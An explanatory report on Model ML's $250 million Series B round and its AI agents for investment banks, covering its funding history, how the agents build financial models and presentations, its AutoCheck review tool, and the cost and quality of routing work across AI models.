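# Model ML's $250 million funding round and its AI agents for banks

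## The company, the round and the work it automates

Model ML is a software company with headquarters in London and New York. It sells AI agents to investment banks, consulting firms and asset managers. An agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out in several steps using software tools. Model ML's agents usually produce a slide presentation, spreadsheet or report of the kind that junior bankers prepare.

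On 17 November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. General Atlantic, a large global investor, and QED Investors, a specialist in financial technology, led the round. Eight others took part, according to the official release, General Atlantic's *Model ML raises $250 million at $1.5 billion valuation* (2026). Y Combinator, FT Partners, 13Books Capital and Latitude had already invested in Model ML. The other four were Airtree, Inception Fund, Forestay Capital and Evolution Equity Partners. Y Combinator is a Californian programme that funds and coaches young startups. FT Partners is an investment bank that works only with financial technology companies, and it has several other roles in Model ML's history.

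The round was a Series B, which is normally a startup's second large sale of shares to professional investors and funds growth once the product has customers. Model ML plans to hire more researchers and engineers in London and New York and to help its clients use the software more widely. In 2026 it opened offices in Paris, Madrid, Tokyo, Singapore and Dubai.

Model ML reported alongside the round that its annual recurring revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year before. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given moment, not the money received over the past year. Business Quarter's *Microsoft backs financial services AI platform* (2026) pointed out that the company has not published the amount in dollars.

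*Model ML raises USD $250 million in Series B round* (Bacudo, 2026) names four customers: HSBC, Deloitte, PwC and FT Partners. FT Partners and HSBC's asset management arm also hold shares in Model ML. Its advisory board includes Noel Quinn, a former chief executive of HSBC, and Axel Weber, a former chairman of UBS. Much of the public praise for Model ML comes from shareholders, which makes it weaker evidence than praise from customers with nothing invested. These ties don't mean that the banks use the software less than they say.

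Claims about the wider customer base are harder to check. In February 2025 Chaz Englander, the chief executive, said Model ML had around 40 customers but declined to name any. That August Model ML (2025) claimed that 10% of the world's top investment banks and private equity firms used its software, a share that depends heavily on which firms count as "top". A year later FT Partners (2026) said three of the Big Four accounting firms were adopting the software. Deloitte and PwC would be two of them, but FT Partners did not name the third.

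### One deal, from first research to due diligence

According to EconoTimes' *Model ML Raises $250 Million in Round Valuing It at $1.5 Billion* (2026), the agents prepare financial models, pitch materials and due diligence reports. Banks often give these tasks to their most junior staff. The following example, which uses an invented company and invented numbers, shows how the tasks fit together in a single deal.

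Suppose a team of bankers wants to persuade a private equity firm to buy a maker of industrial pumps. A private equity firm buys companies with its investors' money and hopes to sell them at a profit some years later. The team's junior members, called analysts, start with research. They go through annual reports, regulatory filings, news and the bank's own files, then write a profile of the pump maker covering what it sells, who owns it and how its sales and profits have changed.

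Then they estimate what it is worth. They usually start with a comparable company analysis, or "comps", a table that compares how the market prices similar businesses relative to their profits. If other pump makers sell for about eight times their yearly profit before interest, tax and depreciation, and this one earns $50 million by that measure, a first estimate of its price is $400 million. The arithmetic is easy, but it takes work to find each figure, check that all the companies define profit in the same way, and record where every number came from. Analysts make such tables day after day, as Lazzaro (2025) observed in *Model ML, a financial research startup automating Wall Street's grunt work*.

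The estimate goes into a financial model, a spreadsheet that calculates a company's future results or value from stated assumptions. For a private equity buyer the standard version models a leveraged buyout, or LBO, which is the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. Say the buyer borrows $240 million of the $400 million price and puts in $160 million itself. Over five years the pump maker's yearly profit grows from $50 million to $65 million, and its spare cash pays off $100 million of the debt. The buyer then sells, again at eight times profit:

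- Sale price: 8 × $65 million = $520 million
- Debt still owed: $240 million − $100 million = $140 million
- Left for the buyer: $520 million − $140 million = $380 million

The business has gained 30% in value, while the buyer's own money has grown to almost 2.4 times the original amount, or about 19% a year. Borrowing magnifies the buyer's gain because the lenders are owed a fixed sum and the buyer keeps the rest. It also makes the return more sensitive to the sale price. If the buyer can sell at only seven times profit, the yearly return falls to about 14.5%. A banker will want to try dozens of such changes, so the spreadsheet needs working formulas that recalculate when an assumption changes, as well as correct numbers.

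The analysts then turn the research and the model into a pitch book, the slide presentation a bank uses to propose a deal or its services to a client. Many pitch books win no business, but each has to follow the bank's template, and every figure on a slide has to match the spreadsheet behind it.

If this one succeeds, the pump maker's owners open a data room, a secure store of the company's documents, to possible buyers and their advisers. In due diligence, the buyer's side reads contracts, accounts, leases and court papers to find out whether the company is what its owners say it is. Perhaps an analyst finds that a customer that accounts for a fifth of sales can leave next spring. That lowers the profit forecast and the return in the LBO model, and several slides are now wrong. Somebody has to find and correct them all, often at short notice. Model ML says its agents can update the spreadsheet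 and the presentation to reflect later developments like this, according to EconoTimes.

### AI models, harnesses and agents

"Model" has two meanings in this business, and they are easy to confuse. A financial model is the spreadsheet described above. An AI model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text and other data, to produce a fitting response to what a user gives it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known AI models.

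If someone gives an AI model the pump maker's annual report, the model can summarise it or draft a paragraph for the company profile. By itself, it cannot open the data room, save an Excel file or recall that this bank puts its sources at the bottom left of each slide. To do those things it needs a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, documents, memory and instructions, and runs its steps. An AI model in a harness can work as an agent.

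Much of what Model ML sells is the harness, the software around an AI model. FT Partners says it connects the model to a firm's own documents and knowledge, outside data providers, Model ML's own datasets and Microsoft Office. Staff can reach their agent through an app, an Office plug-in, email, or a chat service such as Teams or Slack. The AI models are designed to be mostly interchangeable, and the company chooses among several suppliers' models and its own adapted ones. When HSBC Asset Management invested, Model ML quoted Englander as saying that the software coordinating many AI models now sets a product apart more than any single model does. Stanciuc (2026), in *HSBC Asset Management invests in Model ML's 'agentic operating system' for banks*, called this the company's central bet.

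### From rental marketplace to bank software

Model ML is the third company that brothers Chaz and Arnie Englander have run together. The Swedish company Hygglo bought Fat Llama, their online marketplace where people rent belongings from one another, for $41.5 million in 2022, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in Dina's *Model ML raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation for AI agents* (2026). Gopuff, an American rival, bought their rapid delivery service, Fancy. Y Combinator has backed the brothers three times, according to Tech.eu's *Y-Combinator-backed Model ML emerges from stealth with $12M funding* (2025).

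Neither of those businesses had much to do with banking. According to Lazzaro, the brothers built a research tool to guide their own investments, people around them asked about it, and in 2023 they began to turn it into a company.

Model ML worked without publicity until 6 February 2025, when it announced $12 million in funding from a round led by Y Combinator and the London venture firm LocalGlobe. The product Lazzaro saw that month was a workspace rather than a personal agent. It resembled Google Drive and had its own substitutes for Excel, Word and PowerPoint, so that no information had to leave it. A user could ask for a table of comps and watch the columns fill in, with each figure linked to its source document. The agents now deliver work in the software customers already use (Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook), as Business Quarter described, and the company's sales pitch no longer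 includes the substitutes.

The Series A followed on 24 November 2025. FT Partners led it, and Y Combinator, QED Investors, 13Books, Latitude and LocalGlobe also invested. Model ML called the $75 million round "historic" and one of the largest Series A rounds in financial technology. The company declined to give a valuation for this round or the one before it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Raises $75 Million to Take Junior Bankers' Grunt Work* (2025), so there is no earlier public figure to compare with the $1.5 billion valuation of November 2026.

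HSBC Asset Management bought a stake in Model ML on 11 August 2026 through its venture capital programme, which mostly invests in other firms' funds and occasionally buys directly into a company. Neither side published the amount. FT Partners advised Model ML on the deal, so within a year it has been Model ML's customer, its largest Series A backer and its adviser. FT Partners wrote that the investment "aligns incentives" as HSBC extends its use of the software across its divisions. HSBC does now gain if Model ML does well, including from Model ML's sales to HSBC.

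The most recent investor is M12, Microsoft's venture capital fund. Tech.eu's *Microsoft's M12 backs AI unicorn Model ML in strategic investment* (2026) reported its stake on 2 December, two weeks after the Series B. This amount is not public either. Model ML already depends on Microsoft's products. It runs mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and its agents work inside Microsoft's office programs. The two companies plan to look for ways to make agents faster and more efficient in those programs. Cheryl Cheng, M12's managing partner, argued that the next phase of AI adoption in large companies will depend on how well agents work with established applications, Business Quarter reported.

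| Date | Investment | Amount | Led or made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | First announced round | $12 million | Y Combinator and LocalGlobe |
| 24 November 2025 | Series A | $75 million | FT Partners |
| 11 August 2026 | Single investment | Not public | HSBC Asset Management |
| 17 November 2026 | Series B | $250 million | General Atlantic and QED Investors |
| 2 December 2026 (date of report) | Single investment | Not public | M12 |

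### Dates and totals that do not match

According to the Series B announcement, the company left stealth 18 months earlier, which would be May 2025. The interval was actually a little over 21 months, since Lazzaro reported the launch on 6 February 2025 and Tech.eu followed a day later. The company's Series A release, from November 2025, is also loose with dates. In it, Model ML (2025) wrote that it had launched twelve months before and had raised its seed round, a startup's first sizeable funding, six months before. The first date falls before the public launch and may refer to the first sales of the product. The second falls in May 2025, so the company may have been counting its 18 months from there. It may instead have counted from 25 April 2025, the date on a Model ML (2025) page about the $12 million round, although that news was by then eleven weeks old. The difference is small, but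 "18 months" is in the headline of the Series B release and makes the company's rise look faster than it was.

Model ML's founding year is better supported as 2023 than 2024. The company has given 2023 itself, and Dina, citing Bloomberg, repeats it. A company profile titled *Model ML* gives 2024, and Bloomberg's own report on the Series A in November 2025 said the company started "about a year ago". Both of these later dates could come from later milestones. Model ML went through Y Combinator in the winter of 2024, and many startups count their start from that programme.

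Model ML says it has raised $350 million in total, but the three rounds with published amounts add up to $337 million ($12 million, $75 million and $250 million). M12's investment cannot account for the missing $13 million, because the company stated the total before M12's stake became public, and Business Quarter treats that stake as a later addition. The extra money seems to have arrived by August 2026 rather than in the Series B, because Model ML already put its total at over $100 million that month, when the published rounds added up to only $87 million.

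HSBC Asset Management's undisclosed stake is the most obvious source of the $13 million and could account for all of it, but that figure is not a published price for the stake and may include smaller sums. London TechWatch (2025) recorded $12.5 million in total funding right after the $12 million round, which suggests that the company raised half a million dollars before its launch. The seed round that the company dated to about May 2025 may also have been separate from the $12 million round in February, but Bloomberg Law mentions only one round before the Series A, so imprecise dating seems more likely. With M12's money, the total is now above $350 million.

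## How an agent turns a request into a finished document

Suppose the private equity firm in the pump maker example liked the pitch and now wants to bid. Before it can commit $160 million, its investment committee, the senior partners who approve or reject purchases, has to see the case for the deal. An associate, one rank above an analyst, has two days to prepare the presentation.

The fullest public accounts of how Model ML's agents produce such a document come from the company and from OpenAI's *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI sells AI models to Model ML, so both companies have reason to make the process sound smooth, and neither says much about how it fails. The failures and figures in the pump maker example are invented, but each failure could happen in a system built this way.

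### The request and the plan

The associate can start an assignment by email and continue it in PowerPoint without explaining it again. The request includes a brief, which sets out the presentation's purpose and what it must cover, and the relevant files: the data room, the due diligence notes, the LBO model and perhaps an earlier committee presentation. The agent uses these to make a plan, such as checking the profit figures, updating the model, drafting the slides and then reviewing them. According to OpenAI, the harness keeps the original brief in view throughout. Without it, an AI model can drift from the user's request during a long job.

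If a brief is vague, the agent has to resolve the ambiguity early. When the associate asks for "the expected return", the agent must decide whether that means before or after the firm's fees, and whether to assume that the customer that accounts for a fifth of sales stays or leaves. A sample task in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, is much more specific. It identifies the company to value (Capricor Therapeutics), the valuation method, and the part of the model that is already finished.

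Chaz Englander told OpenAI that users of earlier AI models had to break the task down and describe the output they wanted, while GPT‑5.6 Sol gets much closer to the final document. That saves the associate time, but the agent also makes more of the choices the request left open, and someone reading the finished slides may not notice that it made them.

### What the firm sets up in advance

Model ML (2026) lists five things that a customer can configure, for the whole organisation, a team or one person.

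| Element | What it holds | In the pump maker deal |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | A team's method for a kind of task | How this firm builds an LBO model and defines profit |
| Templates | Reusable starting points for common tasks and documents | The committee's usual presentation, with returns on slide three |
| Custom agents | Agents that each produce one particular document | An agent that drafts only committee presentations |
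| Memory | What the agent retains about the user, clients and earlier work | The associate's preference for short slide titles |
| Context | Connected documents, data rooms, client records and email | The pump maker's contracts and the notes from calls with its managers |

Model ML uses the terms "template" and "skill" somewhat loosely. In its August overview, the company calls building an LBO a template. Model ML's *Product Update* (2026) for June describes templates as ready-made document structures and skills as repeatable tasks. Model ML's *Product Update* (2026) for July announced that a skill could itself contain templates, house style and worked examples.

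Whether somebody wrote an instruction down on purpose probably matters more to a bank. A manager can read a skill, approve it and correct it in one place, and all later work follows the correction. Mistakes spread the same way, so a skill with last year's tax rate gives every team the same wrong answer. Memory builds up through use and is harder to supervise. If the associate once asked for a cautious forecast on a shaky deal, the agent might apply the same caution to the pump maker without anyone having decided that it should.

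### Finding the figures and making them agree

The agent next loads the toolkits it needs. A toolkit is a set of related functions, such as those for querying a data provider, editing a document or running code. The AI model has to read a description of each available tool, and a long list makes it more likely to choose badly, so the harness provides toolkits as they are needed. In on-site sessions with OpenAI, Model ML worked out when each toolkit should load. The two teams did this by tracing how the agent planned presentations and selected its tools. If the right toolkit does not load, the agent may use a figure from a web page even though the firm pays for access to a better one.

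The outside sources include several that bankers already use. S&P Capital IQ supplies company accounts, ownership records and analysts' estimates, FactSet supplies market data, and PitchBook covers private companies, deals and funds. Third Bridge provides a library of interviews with industry experts. The agent can also connect to the firm's own email, shared folders, call transcripts, client records in Salesforce and databases such as Snowflake. In February, Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Model ML Acquires Financial Data Platform Captide* that Model ML had bought Captide, a startup that converts company filings into a form AI agents can search and cite.

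Model ML estimates that a single team may rely on hundreds of data services and internal systems. Maintaining a separate connector for each would take a lot of work, so the company supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to data and tools. The customer still has to grant the agent access to each source.

This step should produce a set of figures with their sources, and the figures will often disagree. Say the seller's presentation puts the pump maker's yearly profit at $50 million, while a database that draws on the filed accounts shows $47 million. The seller may have left out the $3 million cost of closing a factory because it won't recur. If the buyer pays eight times profit, that choice adds $24 million to the price. To reconcile the two figures, the agent has to find out why they differ and pick the one that suits the purpose. Without this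 check, it could use the first number it found. PitchBook describes Model ML's agents doing something similar to this reconciliation when they compare a firm's internal findings with PitchBook's data.

Model ML's Grid tool runs large numbers of queries in parallel across many documents and arranges the answers in a structured form. OpenAI reports that the agents have processed data rooms with hundreds of files and more than 100,000 rows in one pass. The agent also has to identify when a short document matters. For example, the pump maker's largest customer may have gained its right to leave in a two-page amendment, which would change the forecast.

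Model ML says that each number in the finished work has a footnote that opens the original document or data record, and that the system gives no answer when the data is missing. The associate can use the footnote to confirm within seconds that the seller claimed $50 million, but not to determine whether that is the right figure to show the committee.

The agent can write and run code to do calculations, which is more dependable than having an AI model do long sums as text. The result will still be wrong if the code uses the wrong formula.

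### Building and inspecting the file

The agent then has to put its results into files that people can work on. In the LBO spreadsheet, the $520 million sale price should be a formula that multiplies the assumed multiple, eight, by the fifth-year profit of $65 million. If the agent types in 520 instead, the sheet looks the same, but the sale price won't update when somebody changes the multiple to seven. Bankers call such a typed-in number a hardcode. The equivalent fault in slides is a chart that is only a picture, which nobody can edit.

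Model ML's *Operator* describes the component that builds the document in Excel, PowerPoint or Word, step by step, as an analyst would. It keeps track of where to read and write, and uses live formulas and tables that recalculate. In July 2026 the company added a separate review of Excel files, which looks for hardcoded values, broken links between cells, assumptions that differ between tabs and totals that don't match, and can correct them.

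Before it returns a presentation, the agent visually inspects every slide. It can then spot problems that are hard to detect from the slide's underlying data, such as text that runs out of its box or a label that covers part of a chart. This inspection would not catch incorrect numbers in a neatly formatted chart.

Deals also change after the file comes back. Suppose the big customer confirms it is leaving, and the associate cuts the fifth-year profit from $65 million to $55 million. At eight times profit, the sale price falls to $440 million. After repaying $140 million of debt, the buyer keeps $300 million, and its yearly return drops from about 19% to about 13%, even if the pump maker pays down its debt on schedule.

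Model ML says its Excel plug-in can push a change like this through every relevant file in the project. Linked formulas handle some of the updates, but a sentence on slide nine that calls the return "close to 20%" contains no formula, so the agent has to find and rewrite it. Buyers have good reason to ask any vendor, including Model ML, what happens when the financial model changes midway. Model ML's *Drafting an IC memo from diligence findings* (2026) recommends this question to prospective buyers because products differ most on this point.

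### AutoCheck and the errors it can miss

A second Model ML agent reviews finished presentations. Model ML got it by buying Flippr, a startup that had spent almost three years developing its software, according to Tech.eu's *AI powerhouse Model ML acquires Flippr* (2025). Model ML renamed the agent AutoCheck and released it to all its customers about four weeks after the purchase.

According to Model ML's *AutoCheck*, the associate uploads the presentation, chooses which checks to run and can add the firm's style guide. AutoCheck marks each problem where it occurs and grades it as an error, a warning or a suggestion. A heat map shows which parts of the presentation have the most problems. The associate gets back an annotated PowerPoint file and a summary for whoever approves the presentation.

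Model ML's *Document Review* lists eight categories of error. Four are mostly proofreading: spelling and grammar, formatting, wrong page references, and leftovers such as placeholder text. The rest need some understanding of the content:

- Calculation errors, such as a column of debts that does not add up to its total.
- Numerical inconsistency, such as a return of 19% on slide three and 13% on slide twenty.
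- Faulty logic, such as a sale planned for a date before the purchase closes.
- Text that does not match its chart, such as a claim of rising margins above a line that falls.

People tend to make these mistakes when they are tired, and software should be good at finding them because it doesn't get tired. Since June 2026, a related feature called AutoFix has been able to correct errors directly in PowerPoint.

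AutoCheck is less likely to catch an error that it shares with the agent that wrote the slides. Suppose the writing agent took the pump maker's $50 million profit from a database that had the wrong year. The same figure appears on six slides and every calculation based on it is correct, so a search for contradictions finds none.

One remedy is to compare the slides with outside data. In *AutoCheck Revolutionises Financial Presentation Reviews with AI*, Englander promised to check them against the customer's own files, FactSet and Capital IQ. This works if the checking agent uses a different source from the agent that made the slides. If both use the same faulty record, the check will only confirm the error. Two agents that run on the same AI model may also misread an ambiguous contract in the same way, as two analysts with the same training might.

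Model ML suggests that teams review only the exceptions AutoCheck raises, instead of every line. If AutoCheck makes the same error as the author, it raises no exception, so a team that follows this advice may never see the error. A sensible precaution would be to have a person trace the few figures the decision depends on (here the profit, the debt and the sale multiple) back to the accounts and contracts, whatever AutoCheck reports.

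There is little public evidence on AutoCheck's accuracy. Model ML's *Testing Autocheck Against Former MBB Consultants* (2025) announced a contest between AutoCheck and two former consultants from leading strategy firms to find errors planted in a presentation, but left the result to a video. Even a clear win would reveal little about errors shared between writing and checking, because AutoCheck had not written the slides.

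### Work that starts without a request

An agent can also start work on a schedule or in response to an event. Since July 2026, users have been able to set an agent to run when a new transcript is ready, when a meeting is about to begin, or when a company on a watchlist reports its earnings. The result arrives by email.

Signals applies the idea to the search for deals. A user defines a market trigger across thousands of companies, such as a new filing or a valuation that crosses a threshold. According to Model ML's *Custom Agents and Forward Deployed Engineers* (2026), when the trigger fires, the system builds an LBO model, checks the internal rate of return (the yearly return on the buyer's money), makes a short "Early Look" presentation and sends it to the right deal team.

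Suppose the private equity firm sets a trigger for any listed pump maker whose total value falls below seven times profit. One with $50 million of profit drops from $400 million to $325 million, or 6.5 times profit. The agent fills in the firm's usual assumptions about debt and growth, calculates the return, and prepares a presentation before the partners have discussed the company.

Some of these presentations will be useless. The price may have fallen because profit is about to collapse, in which case 6.5 times last year's profit is no bargain. A partner can discard a bad presentation in a few minutes. Missed companies are a bigger problem, because a badly set threshold or a gap in the data produces no presentation to alert the firm. The workflow tools that Model ML released in June 2026 include a test mode that a firm could use to check whether a trigger would have flagged deals it already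 knows were good.

In its November funding announcement, General Atlantic describes a more independent agent than this. It says the agent "does not wait for instructions" and, when news breaks about a company, judges whether the development matters before preparing an analysis. Model ML describes less independence on its product pages. In Signals, a person chooses the conditions and the chain of work that follows in advance. The Microsoft Teams plug-in comes closest to unprompted action, because the agent can identify a task in a conversation and do it. There is no public information on how reliably it can tell a real task from a passing remark.

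### What the agent settles and what a person reviews

Within an assignment, the agent orders the steps, picks the tools, writes the formulas and lays out the slides on its own. It also finds the sources unless the user has named them. The agent or the harness chooses an AI model for each step unless the user picks one. A dashboard that Model ML introduced in 2025 shows users the steps, the sources and some of the intermediate calculations as the agent works.

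People are involved mainly before and after the agent produces the document. They configure its skills and triggers, then check the assumptions, sources and message before the document goes to a client or a committee. Model ML says that associates working on committee memos now edit the document, question its judgments and test the risks instead of assembling it. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, found that AI tools were much better at building financial models than a year earlier, but were still prone to error and needed close human review.

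The review depends largely on the customer's discipline. In OpenAI's *Model ML is helping financial firms rebuild with AI* (2025), Englander described agents that gathered data for quarterly earnings summaries, formatted the slides and published them to a company's shared files without human intervention. Any review then happens after colleagues can open the file. That may be fine for an internal summary of public results, but the pump maker presentation supports a $400 million purchase, so the firm would want a named person to approve it first.

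Automatic corrections also need checking. When two slides give different figures for the same return, AutoFix can make them match, but it might keep the wrong figure. Model ML's document tools can compare two versions of a file and line up the changes, so a reviewer can at least see what the software altered.

### Engineers who build agents for a customer

A user can create a simple custom agent by describing the job in a chat. For larger jobs, Model ML sends what it calls forward deployed engineers to work with a customer's team and build agents around the team's routines. The engineers find the tasks the team repeats most often, write a detailed specification for each one, build the agent and test it against the team's real documents and standards. They then put it into daily use and keep refining it.

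At the private equity firm, an engineer might learn that every committee presentation opens with the same five pages, that partners want to see the return at three different sale prices, and that one partner always asks how much profit depends on the largest customer. Little of this is in a manual, but adding it to the agent's specification could make the first draft much more useful than a general chatbot's. Past presentations are a good test of the agent, but they cover only the kinds of deal the firm has already done, so an agent that does well on twenty manufacturers may do badly on the firm's first software company.

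Former bankers, investors and consultants handle implementation and staff training alongside the engineers. The company's August 2026 client list includes Moelis, BDO and EY. EY is probably the third Big Four firm that FT Partners left unnamed. Model ML's engineers continue to own and refine the agents they build, which has drawbacks for both sides. A customer depends on those engineers whenever its process changes, and Model ML needs skilled people as well as software to serve each large client.

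### What changed between July 2025 and November 2026

On 23 July 2025 OpenAI published its interview with Englander, who said truly autonomous agents were "coming next". Six days later Model ML launched AI Modules, which it described as digital team members. Customers set up each module for one task, such as writing company profiles or earnings summaries, by naming its sources and uploading an example of the finished product. Modules could already run on a schedule or after an event, produce PowerPoint, Word and Excel files, and footnote their figures.

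Englander said in 2025 that bankers would come in to find the work done, and the central promise of the November 2026 funding announcement was much the same. The clearest change is in how people use the product. By August 2026 customers no longer had to start with a separate module for each task, because every user had a general agent that remembered their preferences and could call on specialised ones. It worked inside Office, email and Teams, and it could correct some errors, whereas AutoCheck had at first mostly pointed them out.

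Some of the progress came from outside Model ML. The AI models improved a great deal over those sixteen months, which improved every agent built on them. Parts of the harness also come from outside. Englander said in 2025 that the company had replaced some of its own code with MCP tools and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit that runs an agent's cycle of planning and tool use. Model ML's distinctive contribution is more likely to be its document tools, its financial data connections and its work fitting agents to each firm.

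Model ML says customers have become easier to persuade that they need such software. Ajinkya Patwardhan, who sells Model ML in the Middle East, told Yovchev (2026) in *Model ML Dubai Plans as Sovereign Funds & Banks Adopt AI* that a little over a year earlier, clients had struggled to understand what an industry-specific harness was. He said they now formally invite bids for one.

Model ML expects the documents themselves to change next. It already offers web pages in place of some files. A reader can click on a figure to see the financial model behind it, and can ask the agent questions. The page can update continuously or stay fixed at a chosen moment. An investment committee would need a fixed version, at least for its records, so that its members can later show which figures they approved.

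## How tasks are assigned to AI models, and what they cost

An agent preparing the pump maker presentation might call on AI models dozens of times to read contracts, calculate the return, write slides and check them. Suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for each call by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The tokens a model writes (output) cost more than the tokens it reads (input). Model ML tries to control the bill by routing, which means choosing an AI model for each task or step based on quality, speed and cost.

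### Why the harness affects the bill

An AI model retains nothing between calls. If a contract read in the first call is needed again in the fifth, the harness has to resend it, along with the instructions and the results so far, so the input grows during a job. If the first call contains 20,000 input tokens and each later call adds 5,000, ten calls use 425,000 input tokens in total and twenty use 1.35 million. Doubling the number of calls therefore more than triples the total input.

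Suppliers usually give a large discount when a call begins with the same text as an earlier one, because they can reuse part of the computation. This is called caching. The cost of a task is then:

**Cost per task = the sum, over all calls, of (new input tokens × their price) + (cached input tokens × their price) + (output tokens × their price)**

The prices and quantities in this example are illustrative.

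| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $5 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $25 | $10 |
| Calls needed | 3 | 11 |
| Input tokens per call | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Output tokens per call | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per task, no caching | $0.75 | $1.54 |
| Cost per task, 90% of input cached at a tenth of the price | $0.26 | $0.47 |

Model B costs 60% less per token than Model A but about twice as much per task. It uses 660,000 input tokens ($1.32) and 22,000 output tokens ($0.22), for a total of $1.54. Model A uses 120,000 input tokens ($0.60) and 6,000 output tokens ($0.15), for a total of $0.75. Without caching, Model B would be cheaper only if it could finish the task in five calls.

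Real prices differ by more than this. According to kenhuangus (2026), in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 and $4.25.

The harness affects almost everything in the table except the prices. It determines how much earlier material to resend, how much to summarise, and how often to retry a failing tool. Model ML made this argument in August 2026 when it introduced the Composite, its benchmark for comparing AI models on finance tasks inside its harness.

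Outside evidence supports this. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in different harnesses on 220 investment research questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 20.7% of the grading criteria with only a web search tool, at $0.55 a question, and 43.5% with six finance tools, at $2.80. Claude Opus 4.8 also improved and cost more, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the extra tools. The researchers work for Samaya AI, which builds finance agents, so their finding that Samaya's own system came first deserves more caution than these comparisons. In *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a harness designed for finance raised the same AI model's score from 25.3% to 32.4%.

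The number of steps also affects the cost. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash took almost 26 rounds per question and cost $2.41, while Opus 4.8 took eight rounds and cost $2.61. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, became cheaper at its highest reasoning setting because it used fewer tools.

Token counts are a poor substitute for this calculation. Model ML reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, gave results comparable to those of its two most expensive rivals with up to 66% fewer tokens. In figures OpenAI published in August, Sol used 36% fewer tokens than Claude Opus 5 to make a spreadsheet, but about 15% more to make a presentation.

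### The cost-quality frontier

For a given type of task, the cost-quality frontier is the set of AI models for which no alternative is both better and cheaper. Four of the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested in the harness with finance tools were on it:

| AI model | Criteria met | Cost per question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 42.8% | $0.63 | 297 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 46.4% | $0.90 | 336 seconds |
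| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | $3.03 | 171 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.2% | $4.06 | 165 seconds |

GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which means their makers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. Gemini 3.6 Flash was not on the frontier because Kimi K3 scored slightly higher at less than half the cost.

A router can use such a table by setting a minimum quality and picking the cheapest model that reaches it. It would choose Kimi K3 for a minimum of 45% and Fable 5 for 48%. The frontier rules out bad choices, but a model on it may still not be worth its price. Sol scores 0.4 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 but costs $2.13 more per question, which few banks would pay unless they needed faster answers.

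Model ML tests AI models on several types of finance task and routes work according to the results. In the pump maker deal, the agent could send hundreds of contracts to a cheap model and give the LBO calculation to a stronger one. The company has not explained how its software recognises the type of task, or how much quality it will give up for a given saving. Both matter for mixed requests such as "What happens to our return if the largest customer leaves?", which requires a search through contracts and then a valuation.

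Model ML sometimes describes its routing as a choice for each task and sometimes as a choice for each step. Switching models at every step can waste the cache. If the agent has been using Model A from the example above and 90% of its 40,000 input tokens are cached, the next call costs about 8.8 cents. The same call to Model B costs 10 cents because B has no cached copy, even though B is much cheaper per token. Switching saves money only if B handles at least one more call after that. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, can keep a conversation on the model chosen for its first turn, which preserves the cache but gives up later chances to switch.

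### What Model ML found in August 2026

The first published Composite compared 13 AI models on hundreds of tasks written by finance specialists. Fixed checks and AI graders scored the results.

| Type of task | Highest scores | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical finance (calculations across several companies) | Opus 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | None close enough |
| Finding figures in a single filing | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra: 93% of Fable 5's score at about 2% of its cost |
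| Research across many documents | Gemini 3.6 Flash, then Opus 5 and Fable 5 | GLM 5.2: within a few points at a small fraction of the cost |
| Financial workflows (analyses with many steps) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra: within a point at a small fraction of the cost |
| PowerPoint creation | Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 5, almost level | GPT-5.6 Luna: about 5% of Fable 5's cost, but visibly worse |
| Excel model creation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra: level with Opus 5 at about a quarter of the cost |

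Terra and Luna are cheaper versions of GPT-5.6. On single filings, Terra scored about 78%, which is 93% of Fable 5's score of 83.7%. The 93% figure understates the gap, because Terra lost over a third more marks than Fable 5 did.

Whether Terra's lower price is worth the extra errors depends on what an error costs the bank. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scores are the share of figures each model gets right, and that Fable 5 costs $1 per figure and Terra 2 cents. Over a thousand figures, Terra would save $980 and make about 59 more mistakes, or roughly $17 saved per extra mistake. If an analyst needed half an hour to find and fix each one, the analyst's pay would cancel the saving. A bank doing only an initial screening of companies may not need to fix them all.

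Model ML concluded that the most cost-effective model was different in every category. That is hard to reconcile with its own findings, in which Terra was the standout bargain for financial workflows, Excel and single filings. A bank might have captured much of the benefit by simply using Terra for most work and Sol for the hardest calculations.

The costs are based on suppliers' published token prices. They exclude financial data subscriptions and the time people spend reviewing the work, and they are not what banks pay Model ML.

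### Newer models have already changed the ranking

In September 2026, Model ML repeated part of the test with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This time it published costs in dollars. A dash marks a figure the company did not state.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
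| Analytical finance | 93.2 for $6.92 | 92.5 for $5.23 | 92.4 for $0.97 | – |
| Financial workflows | 72.4 for $1.61 | 60.0 for $1.82 | 76.3 for $0.45 | – |
| Single documents | 86.3 for $0.68 | – | 81.5 for about a third as much | 83.0 |
| Many documents | 78.7 for $2.11 | – | 63.2 for $0.45 | 76.8 for $0.97 |

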